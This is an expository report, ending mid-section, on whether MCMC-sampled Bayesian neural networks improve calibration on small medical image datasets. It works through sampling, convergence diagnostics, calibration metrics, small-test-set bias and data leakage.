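# Do Bayesian neural networks sampled by MCMC give better-calibrated uncertainty on small medical image datasets?

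## Point estimates, posterior sampling and calibration

Neural networks that classify medical images return a probability for each possible diagnosis. A hospital can use these probabilities to let the software handle cases classified with high confidence and send the rest to a doctor. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this arrangement for automated diagnosis. The arrangement fails when the network is confident and wrong. If a classifier trained on a few hundred scans gives a malignant lesion a 99% probability of being benign, the case won't be sent to a doctor under any referral threshold below 99%, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from the easy cases.

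This kind of overconfidence is common. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the main reasons high-risk fields such as medical image analysis still make limited use of these systems. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) says that it leaves clinicians with no principled way to decide which outputs to trust.

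One proposed remedy is a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an image into a prediction. A standard network keeps one set of weights, while a BNN averages its predictions over many sets. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for drawing those sets. Experiments are needed to determine whether the averaging makes the probabilities more trustworthy when a clinic has only tens to a few thousand labelled images.

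### One set of weights

Write $w$ for the weights, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. The network computes $p(y \mid x, w)$, a probability for each label. Given training data $D$ of $N$ labelled images, maximum likelihood training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable:

$$w_{\text{ML}} = \arg\max_w \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training adds a term $\log p(w)$ to the log-likelihood, where the prior distribution $p(w)$ describes which weights $w$ are plausible before any data arrive. A Gaussian prior centred on zero turns this term into weight decay, a penalty on large weights (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*). Maximum likelihood and MAP training both end with a single $w$, so both produce a point-estimate network.

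The probabilities such a network outputs are not a reliable measure of how much it has learned. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a model can be uncertain even when its top probability is close to 1, especially for inputs far from the training data. Guo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing its top probabilities towards 1. A large network trained on a few hundred images can easily reach that stage.

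### Many sets of weights

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of the training labels under a given set of weights:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. To classify a new image, the Bayesian network averages over it, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

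$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m), \qquad w_m \sim p(w \mid D)$$

The sum on the right is a Monte Carlo average. We draw $M$ sets of weights from the posterior, run the image through the network once with each set, and average the probabilities. Each draw counts equally because more probable weights already appear more often in the sample.

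The size of the training set affects the posterior through the likelihood, which is a product with one factor per image. Suppose one set of weights gives each image's correct label a 1% higher probability than another set does. After 100 images, the better set is only $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times as probable, so both should contribute to the average. After 10,000 images, the ratio is about $10^{43}$ and the worse set contributes almost nothing. With few labels, many different networks therefore remain plausible, and a point estimate uses just one of them.

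Three networks drawn from the posterior might fit the training scans about equally well but give the same lesion probabilities of malignancy of 98%, 70% and 15%. Averaging these predictions gives 61%, which is a reason to refer the case. A clinic that had trained only the first network would have seen 98% and treated the case as settled.

This lowering of confidence is partly arithmetic, because the highest probability in the averaged prediction can never exceed the average of the individual networks' highest probabilities. In the example, that average is 84% (98% for malignant, 70% for malignant, 85% for benign). The averaged prediction can be well calibrated even when individual networks are badly overconfident. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found that some sampled networks gave the true label of an image a probability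 near 1 while others gave it a probability near 0, and they remark that "a mixture of overconfident experts can still make well-calibrated predictions".

Averaging the sampled networks' predictions can fail to improve calibration in two ways. If every network relies on the same misleading cue, such as a ruler that dermatologists lay beside suspicious moles, the networks agree and the average stays confident. If the individual networks are already well calibrated, averaging can make the predictions underconfident. Theory therefore gives a reason to expect improvement on small datasets but doesn't guarantee it. Xu and colleagues report that both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian networks often get worse when clinical data are scarce and imbalanced, although they are referring to approximations that need less computation than MCMC.

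### Drawing the weights: Metropolis-Hastings

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, and neither does $p(D)$, which would require adding up the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. MCMC avoids computing $p(D)$ by working with ratios in which it cancels, so only the product $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ is needed.

The basic algorithm is Metropolis-Hastings. In the Python tutorial by Chandra and Simmons (2023), *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC*, it runs as follows:

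1. Start from some set of weights $w$.
2. Propose new weights $w'$, for instance by adding a little random noise to $w$.
3. Compute the ratio $r = \dfrac{p(D \mid w')\,p(w')}{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}$. (If proposals in one direction are likelier than in the other, a correction factor enters here. For symmetric noise it equals 1.)
4. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. If $u < r$, move to $w'$. Otherwise stay at $w$ and record $w$ again.
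5. Repeat from step 2.

The chain always accepts a move to more probable weights and sometimes accepts a move to less probable ones. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

An invented case with a single weight shows the steps. A model gives the probability of malignancy as $\sigma(wx)$, where $x$ is one number measured from the scan, such as the irregularity of a lesion's border, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training set is four scans, all with $x = 1$, of which three are malignant and one is benign. The prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Up to a constant, the posterior is

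$$\sigma(w)^3\,\bigl(1-\sigma(w)\bigr)\,e^{-w^2/2}$$

Start at $w = 0$, where this expression equals 0.0625.

| Current $w$ | Proposed $w'$ | Value at $w'$ | Ratio $r$ | Random $u$ | Next $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0637 | 1.02 | any | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0110 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1.0 (rejected) |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0795 | 1.25 | any | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0423 | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.3 |

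The chain so far is 0, 1, 1, 0.4, −0.3. Averaging $\sigma(w)$ over these five values gives a 60% chance of malignancy for a new scan with $x = 1$. The exact posterior average is 62%, so the estimate is close, though partly by luck with such a short chain.

Of the two point estimates, maximum likelihood gives 75% at $x = 1$, which is the observed three out of four. MAP gives 62%, the same as the full posterior average, so the lower confidence at this point comes almost entirely from the prior. For a scan with $x = 3$, well outside the training data, maximum likelihood gives 96%, MAP 82% and the posterior average 72%. Averaging matters most where plausible weights lead to different predictions, which tends to happen away from the training images. If a study compares a Bayesian network with a point-estimate network that had little or no weight decay, some of the gain may therefore come from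 the prior rather than from the averaging. Guo and colleagues found that more weight decay kept improving the calibration of an ordinary network well past the setting that was best for accuracy.

Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, and a random step in so many dimensions nearly always lands on less probable weights. Practical samplers therefore use gradients to choose their steps, as in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and its approximate mini-batch version, stochastic gradient HMC. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, rejects MCMC for deep learning as too slow because every iteration has to read all the data and the number of iterations grows very rapidly with the number of weights. With only 300 scans, reading all the data is largely no longer a problem, but the number of iterations still is.

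### Has the chain run long enough?

MCMC is guaranteed to sample from the posterior only in the long run, and real chains are finite. Early draws reflect the starting point more than the posterior, so users discard them as burn-in. Chandra and Simmons discard the first quarter of the chain for a one-parameter problem and expect to discard about half for a neural network.

The remaining draws are not independent, because each one starts from the last and so resembles it. This is called autocorrelation. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. The random error in an average, called its standard error, is the standard deviation of the draws divided by the square root of the effective sample size. Suppose the probability of malignancy for one scan varies across draws with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The averaged probability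 then has a standard error of 1 point if the effective sample size is 400, but 10 points if it is 4, even if the computer has stored many thousands of draws.

A chain can also sit in one region of the posterior and look perfectly steady while missing others. The standard defence is to run several chains from scattered starting points and compare them. The usual statistic is $\hat{R}$ ("R-hat"). For chains of $L$ draws each, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. Then

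$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{L-1}{L} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

If the chains agree, $V$ is tiny and $\hat{R}$ is close to 1. Two chains of 100 draws, each with variance 0.25, with means of 0.2 and 1.0, give $V = 0.32$ and $\hat{R} = 1.51$. This is a clear failure to converge, even though either chain alone might look fine. For many years, researchers accepted values below 1.1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, show that $\hat{R}$ can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge. They recommend at least four chains, a refined $\hat{R}$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

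Neural networks rarely meet that standard, partly for a harmless reason. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but none of its predictions. Two chains that settle on versions of a network that differ only by such swaps will have a very high $\hat{R}$ for the weights but identical outputs. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) concludes that the classical diagnostics are not useful for Bayesian neural networks for this kind of reason, and proposes checks within each chain and layer instead. The other option is to compute $\hat{R}$ on the predicted probabilities. Izmailov and colleagues computed it for both the weights and the predicted probabilities of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. About 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1, while some weights had very large values.

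Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, argue that a chain that has not converged over the weights can still yield a valuable posterior predictive distribution. Their examples are small fully connected networks. Other researchers still report convergence for the weights. In *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025), a materials and chemistry paper, 95–99% of weights had $\hat{R}$ between 1.0 and 1.1. These values meet the older threshold of 1.1 but don't show whether the weights meet the newer, stricter one. A clinic uses the predictions, so agreement between chains on the predicted probabilities is more relevant evidence. If a study reports neither kind of diagnostic, its results describe the sampler's output, which may not resemble the posterior.

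### Three methods that are not MCMC

Much of the literature on uncertainty in medical imaging uses methods that also average several predictions but draw no Markov chain.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several point-estimate networks, each trained from a different random initialization. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, suggest five networks as a default and present the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Izmailov and colleagues consider it a rough approximation to the Bayesian average that represents only the peaks of the posterior.

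Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Gal and Ghahramani also keep it on at prediction time, pass each image through the network several times and average the outputs. They interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference. Chandra and Simmons reject the method as a substitute for MCMC, arguing that the user knows neither the prior nor much about the posterior.

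Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. It adjusts the means and variances to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $q$ and the posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The version by Blundell and colleagues only doubles the number of parameters. However, a Gaussian has a fixed shape, so it cannot represent a posterior with several separate peaks.

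None of the three methods is MCMC. The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo dropout refers only to averaging over random draws, and readers cannot tell from the word "Bayesian" in a paper's title how its weights were obtained.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Formally, if $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $\hat{p}$ the confidence in it, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

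$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

No single prediction can be calibrated or miscalibrated in this sense. It takes a whole test set to find out.

A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, then plot the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ test cases, of which $n_b$ fall into bin $b$,

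$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Two other scores look at each case separately. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises a low probability for the true label, and does so without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score is a squared error over the $K$ classes, where $t_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of case $i$ and 0 for the others:

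$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(t_{ik} - p(y=k \mid x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Some papers leave out the division by $n$ or by $K$, so values from different papers are not always comparable. Lower is better for all three measures.

Take ten invented predictions on a two-class problem, benign or malignant.

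| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.09. For the NLL, a correct prediction at 95% contributes $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ and the wrong one contributes $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$. The total over the ten cases is 6.80, so the NLL is 0.68. With two classes, the Brier score of a case reduces to the square of the probability assigned to the wrong label, which is 0.0025 for a correct prediction at 95% and 0.9025 for the wrong one. The total is 2.165, so the Brier score is 0.22. The one confident mistake accounts for more than two fifths of each total. A classifier that assigned 50% to every case would have an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, so by NLL this classifier is barely better than chance,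 even though it gets seven out of ten cases right.

Ten cases are far too few for a real estimate, and ECE in particular is biased on small test sets. ECE also has a weakness that more data will not fix. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a classifier which always states the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no help in deciding which cases to check. Compare two classifiers that are both 70% accurate. The first assigns 70% confidence to every prediction. The second assigns 90% to half its cases, of which 90% are correct, and 50% to the other half, of which 50% are correct. ECE is zero for both, but the Brier score is 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second, and the NLL is 0.61 against 0.51. NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the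 best expected score only by stating the true probabilities, so the second classifier scores better for separating doubtful cases from safe ones. However, both scores mix calibration with accuracy, and a better NLL alone does not show which of the two improved. A study that reports ECE together with a proper score is therefore more useful than one that reports either alone.

### More accurate and worse calibrated

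A more accurate network can be worse calibrated. Network A is correct on 78% of test scans with an average confidence of 80%, while network B is correct on 85% with an average confidence of 97%. Over 1,000 scans, these confidence levels correspond to 200 expected errors for A and 30 for B, but A makes 220 and B makes 150. Someone who relied on B's probabilities to plan second readings would expect only a fifth of the errors that actually occur. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it is at least 0.02 for A and 0.12 for B.

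Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. During part of the deep network's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test images got worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy", so a paper that reports only higher accuracy for a Bayesian network has not addressed its calibration.

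Temperature scaling can also correct B's overconfidence with little computation. It divides the network's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities, by one number chosen on held-out labelled data. (It is unrelated to the posterior temperature that some samplers use to sharpen the distribution over weights.) If B were a two-class network with a confidence of exactly 97% on every scan, dividing by 2 would lower that to 85%, its true accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the procedure leaves accuracy unchanged. So a fair test of MCMC should arguably include a temperature-scaled point-estimate network as well as an unscaled one. Temperature scaling has less of an advantage on a small dataset, because the held-out images have to come out of an already short supply.

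### Kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar images

For the lesion with an average of 61%, the three networks gave 98%, 70% and 15%. The average would be the same if all three had given 61%, but the kind of uncertainty would be different. Disagreement between plausible networks is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and shrinks as labelled scans are added. Agreement on a middling probability suggests aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself, such as a blurred scan or a lesion that experienced pathologists label differently, and which more training scans do not reduce. Small datasets mainly increase epistemic uncertainty, which cannot be estimated from disagreement when there is only one set of weights. ECE, NLL and the Brier score evaluate only the averaged probability, so they cannot separate the two kinds.

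Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning inputs unlike the training images, is a separate task. Examples include scans from another manufacturer's machine or of a disease absent from the training set. Detecting them is useful to a clinic, but success at it is not evidence of calibration. The usual test checks whether the network is less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which depends only on how the confidences are ranked. A network can therefore separate the two groups perfectly even if every probability it outputs is too high. It can also be well calibrated on scans from its own hospital and still give 99% confidence to an image that isn't a scan. Izmailov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their sampled networks, which were good at detecting unfamiliar images but surprisingly poor at classifying familiar ones after blurring or added noise.

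### What a study has to show

An experiment bears directly on small medical datasets and MCMC only if it samples the weights by MCMC, uses medical images, trains on at most a few thousand labelled images, and measures calibration, not just accuracy or out-of-distribution detection.

In one comparison in Valdenegro-Toro's notes, Monte Carlo dropout cut calibration error by around 40% relative to the same network without dropout. This is typical of results that come close to this report's question but don't answer it. The comparison measured calibration, but it did not use MCMC, medical images or a small dataset. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples.

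## How small datasets blur comparisons of calibration

A clinic with 500 labelled scans needs them both to train a network and to test it. If it trains on 400, it has 100 left to check whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. The shortage weakens the model and also makes its measured calibration noisier. That noise can hide a real advantage of a Bayesian network or create the appearance of one that doesn't exist. Test sets of this size are common. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Among papers with a test set, the median size was 500 images, and a quarter had about 100 or fewer.

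### ECE on a small test set

A perfectly calibrated network might have a confidence close to 90% on each of 100 test images. If we sort the images by confidence and split them into ten bins of ten, the network will classify nine images per bin correctly on average, but the number will vary by chance.

| Correct in the bin | Probability | Gap from 90% | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
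| 9 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.013 | 0.30 or more | 0.004 |

The last column adds up to 0.07, after rounding. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, will therefore be about 7 points for a network whose true calibration error is zero. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, because ECE ignores their sign. The result also varies between test sets, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

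For $m$ images in a bin and a true accuracy of $p$, chance alone produces an expected gap of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi m}}$$

With 1,000 test images in ten bins this is 2.4 points, and it takes about 5,700 images to bring it below 1.

The bias does not cancel when two networks are compared on the same test images. Suppose a second network also assigns 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Its true calibration error is 10 points, and the same calculation gives an expected ECE of 12. The expected difference in ECE between the networks is then 5 points, although the true difference is 10. If MCMC improves calibration, ECE on a small test set will tend to understate the improvement. A less accurate network can also look worse calibrated when it isn't. For example, a perfectly calibrated network that assigns 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected ECE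 of 11 points in this setting.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in more realistic simulations. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten networks trained on photographs, then drew artificial test sets from those curves so that they knew the true calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated networks. In another simulation, with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, they needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500 samples, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%. They measured a root-mean-square gap, which weights large errors more heavily than ECE does, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for medical papers that report ECE.

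Binning can also make calibration error look too small, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same wide bin cancel out. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates change with the choice of bins, and that nobody can estimate calibration error from finite data without assuming something about how accuracy varies with confidence.

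### Corrections and alternatives

The simplest remedy is to use fewer bins. With two bins of 50 images instead of ten bins of ten, the expected ECE of the calibrated network falls from 7 points to 3.3, but more overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out inside each bin. Bins that hold equal numbers of images (equal-mass bins) also help. Networks tend to give most images a high confidence, so with equal-width bins the lower ones can hold only a handful of images, and the noise is greatest there. Roelofs and colleagues found consistently less bias with equal-mass bins.

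A debiased estimator subtracts the amount that chance adds to the squared gap between accuracy and confidence, which is about $a(1-a)/(m-1)$ in a bin of $m$ images with accuracy $a$. If 8 of 10 images are right at 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is $0.8 \times 0.2 / 9 = 0.018$. The corrected value is below zero, so this bin gives no evidence of miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues recommend this estimator for networks that are close to calibrated. For the others they prefer their own method, which keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. When they chose a recalibration method for each of the ten networks, they found the best one three times using ordinary ECE and seven times using their own measure.

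Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to the network's probabilities on part of the test set and measure how much it improves a score on the rest. On average this gives a lower bound on the true calibration error, and they show that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. A better correction gives a tighter bound, but 100 images provide little data for fitting one, so the bound may be well below the true error.

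Proper scoring rules avoid the bias. The Brier score is a plain average over cases, so its expected value is the same on 100 images as on a million. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) tested how estimates of the gain from recalibration change as the test set grows. The common calibration estimators could greatly overstate or understate the gain, and only an estimator derived from the Brier score was stable at all sizes. For this reason, *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports the Brier score next to ECE and relies on the Brier score when the two disagree. The same study found that rerunning some of its estimators with a newer version of the same software library changed the calibration error by up to 0.23, with the worst changes where labelled data were scarcest.

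An unbiased score can still be noisy. Suppose two networks make the same ten mistakes on 100 two-class images, one with 90% confidence throughout and the other with 99%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.090 and 0.098. If each network had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be 0.038, far larger than the difference itself. Subtracting the scores case by case on the same images cuts the standard error to 0.005. The difference is then about one and a half standard errors, and reaching two would take about 180 images. Simply counting mistakes is more informative here, because 99% confidence implies one mistake in 100 and there are ten. Uniform overconfidence of this size is therefore easy to find, but smaller calibration errors, or ones that differ between confidence levels, are not.

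Confidence intervals are harder to construct for ECE than for other scores. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and recomputes the score. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the recomputed scores, was the most robust. Classification scores typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 0.1 wide, and the intervals tended to fail when the classes were imbalanced. The study covered measures such as accuracy but no calibration measure. Sampling noise already inflates ECE, and resampling adds more noise, which inflates it further. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a squared version of ECE, with different variance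 formulas for calibrated and miscalibrated models, but its guarantee holds only as the test set becomes large.

### Many images from one patient

The number of images often exaggerates the size of a test set. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) evaluates networks on 977 cardiac MRI slices that come from 50 patients. Slices from one heart look alike, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on its neighbours. For $n$ images with $k$ per patient and a correlation $\rho$ between scores within a patient, the effective number of independent images is about

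$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.5, the 977 slices would carry as much information as 95 independent ones. The paper's slice-level intervals are narrower than its patient-level intervals.

The remedy is to resample patients instead of images. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (Antonijevic and Vidakovic, 2026) describes the procedure for 1,880 mammograms from 308 patients. The procedure draws patients with replacement, keeps every image of each patient drawn, and recomputes the score, repeating this 2,000 times. To compare two models, it uses the same draws for both and takes the difference within each draw, so an unusually hard set of patients affects both models alike. The paper applies the procedure to a ranking score, but it works equally well for a difference in Brier score. Other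 data need other groupings. For example, *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) groups 681 colonoscopy images into 273 video sequences. Retraining a network from new random starts adds no test cases, as *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting* (2026) notes about its own test set of 26 patients.

Patients matter even more when researchers divide the data into training and test sets. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from MRI slices. They split the data once by subject and once by slice; the slice split put slices of the same brain in both sets. On 34 subjects from an Alzheimer's dataset, one network reached 57% accuracy with the subject split and 99% with the slice split. With randomly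 assigned labels, accuracy should be about 50%, but the slice split still produced about 96% because the networks had learned to recognise the subjects.

Yagis and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but leakage would distort it as well. A network that is 99% confident about brains it saw in training is right 99% of the time on a leaked test set, which hides its overconfidence on new patients. A comparison on such data might show no room for MCMC to improve calibration. Leakage doesn't always have such a large effect. Antonijevic and Vidakovic found that splitting by image raised their ranking score only from 0.806 to 0.818, probably because eight moderately similar mammograms leak less information than dozens of nearly identical slices. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or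 patches, and that few of those using convolutional networks reported a split by subject.

Repeated splits make better use of a small dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into five groups and test on each group in turn after training on the other four. All 500 scans serve as test images, and with ten bins of 50, the noise in ECE falls from 7 points to 3.3. The result describes the average behaviour of five networks, which is arguably what a comparison of methods should describe. The drawback for MCMC is the extra computation, because every split needs new chains.

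### Another training set, another winner

A small training set creates a calibration error that more test data can't remove. In the earlier example with four scans, the posterior average gave a new scan with $x = 1$ a 62% probability of malignancy. If the true rate among such scans is 75%, that probability is 13 points too low, and the ECE would be 0.13 even on an unlimited test set of such scans.

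Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, concludes from this kind of case that calibration error is the wrong test for Bayesian models and ensembles. The posterior can be reasonable given four scans, but the errors don't average out because all the test cases depend on the same unknown weights. Gopal would instead simulate labels using weights drawn from the posterior and check whether the observed calibration error falls within the simulated range. This is a sensible check on the posterior, but a clinic acts on the 62%, and a 13-point error does the same harm whether or not the posterior was reasonable. ECE therefore remains relevant to the clinic, although a Bayesian network trained on very few images will usually show some miscalibration even if the sampler works perfectly.

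With a different four scans, the error would have been different. How much does this luck affect comparisons between methods? Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, set out to measure it. They compared six methods:

- MAP training, as the point-estimate baseline
- Monte Carlo dropout
- deep ensembles
- variational inference, in the version by Blundell and colleagues
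- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training
- conformal prediction, which sets the width of its prediction intervals from the errors on held-out cases

The tasks were regression problems, where the network predicts a number. One dataset was synthetic, with noise that varied with the input. The other four were real and concerned the energy efficiency of buildings, the strength of concrete, the movement of a robot arm (Kin8nm) and the resistance of yacht hulls. Zhan and colleagues set aside a fixed 30% of each dataset as the test set. From the rest they drew 50 random training sets at each size, with sizes ranging from 30 to 500 examples where the data allowed, and trained every method from scratch on each set.

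Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions that does much the same job as the Brier score. Lower is better. They then fitted a hierarchical model to the scores. If $y_{m,i}$ is the score of method $m$ on training set $i$,

$$y_{m,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_m + \gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2)$$

Here $\mu_m$ is method $m$'s long-run average, $\gamma_i$ is a shift that all methods share because training set $i$ happened to be easy or hard, and $\sigma_m$ is method $m$'s own variability. Fitting the model yields many plausible sets of values for the $\mu_m$, and the share of sets in which $\mu_A$ is below $\mu_B$ is the probability that method A beats method B. The probabilities that dropout beats deep ensembles were as follows.

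| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Yacht | Kin8nm | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | – | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the synthetic data, the probability rises from 0.014 with 30 training examples to 1.000 with 50, but on Energy it falls from 1.000 with 50 examples to 0.019 with 200. Ensembles win on Yacht and dropout wins on Kin8nm. On Concrete, neither method quite reaches the 0.95 that Zhan and colleagues require, even with 500 examples. A paper that used only one of these datasets at one size could have reported either method as the clear winner, depending on which dataset and size it used.

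These probabilities are somewhat too close to 0 or 1, because all the training sets of one size come from the same pool and overlap heavily at the larger sizes. Two draws of 500 from the synthetic pool of 840 share about 300 examples on average. The test set is also fixed, so a value of 1.00 applies only to that pool and that test set. The reversals are large enough that I expect most of them to remain under a stricter analysis, but the exact figures are less reliable.

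CRPS also mixes accuracy with calibration, so a better CRPS doesn't always mean better calibration. Zhan and colleagues checked calibration separately by counting how often the true value fell inside a 90% prediction interval. On Energy with 200 examples, ensembles had a better CRPS than dropout, but their intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time, compared with 92% for dropout. This coverage also varied between small training sets, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for dropout and 17 for SWAG when each set had 50 synthetic examples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) reports a similar problem with tissue images, where the coverage of conformal prediction varied widely between held-out sets of 10 or 50 images and became stable only with larger sets.

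### The minimum detectable difference

A probability of 1.000 describes averages over many training sets, but a clinic has only one. Zhan and colleagues therefore ask how large the true difference between two methods must be for a new experiment to put them in the right order with probability $\gamma$. They call this the minimum detectable difference (MDD):

$$\text{MDD}(n, \gamma) = z_\gamma\,\sigma_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 = \text{Var}(\mu_A - \mu_B \mid \text{scores}) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

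The variance term is the remaining uncertainty about the average difference, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the variabilities of the two methods at training size $n$. The multiplier $z_\gamma$ comes from the normal distribution and is 0.84 for $\gamma = 0.80$. (The paper's appendix prints 1.28, which belongs to 0.90, but its results fit 0.84.)

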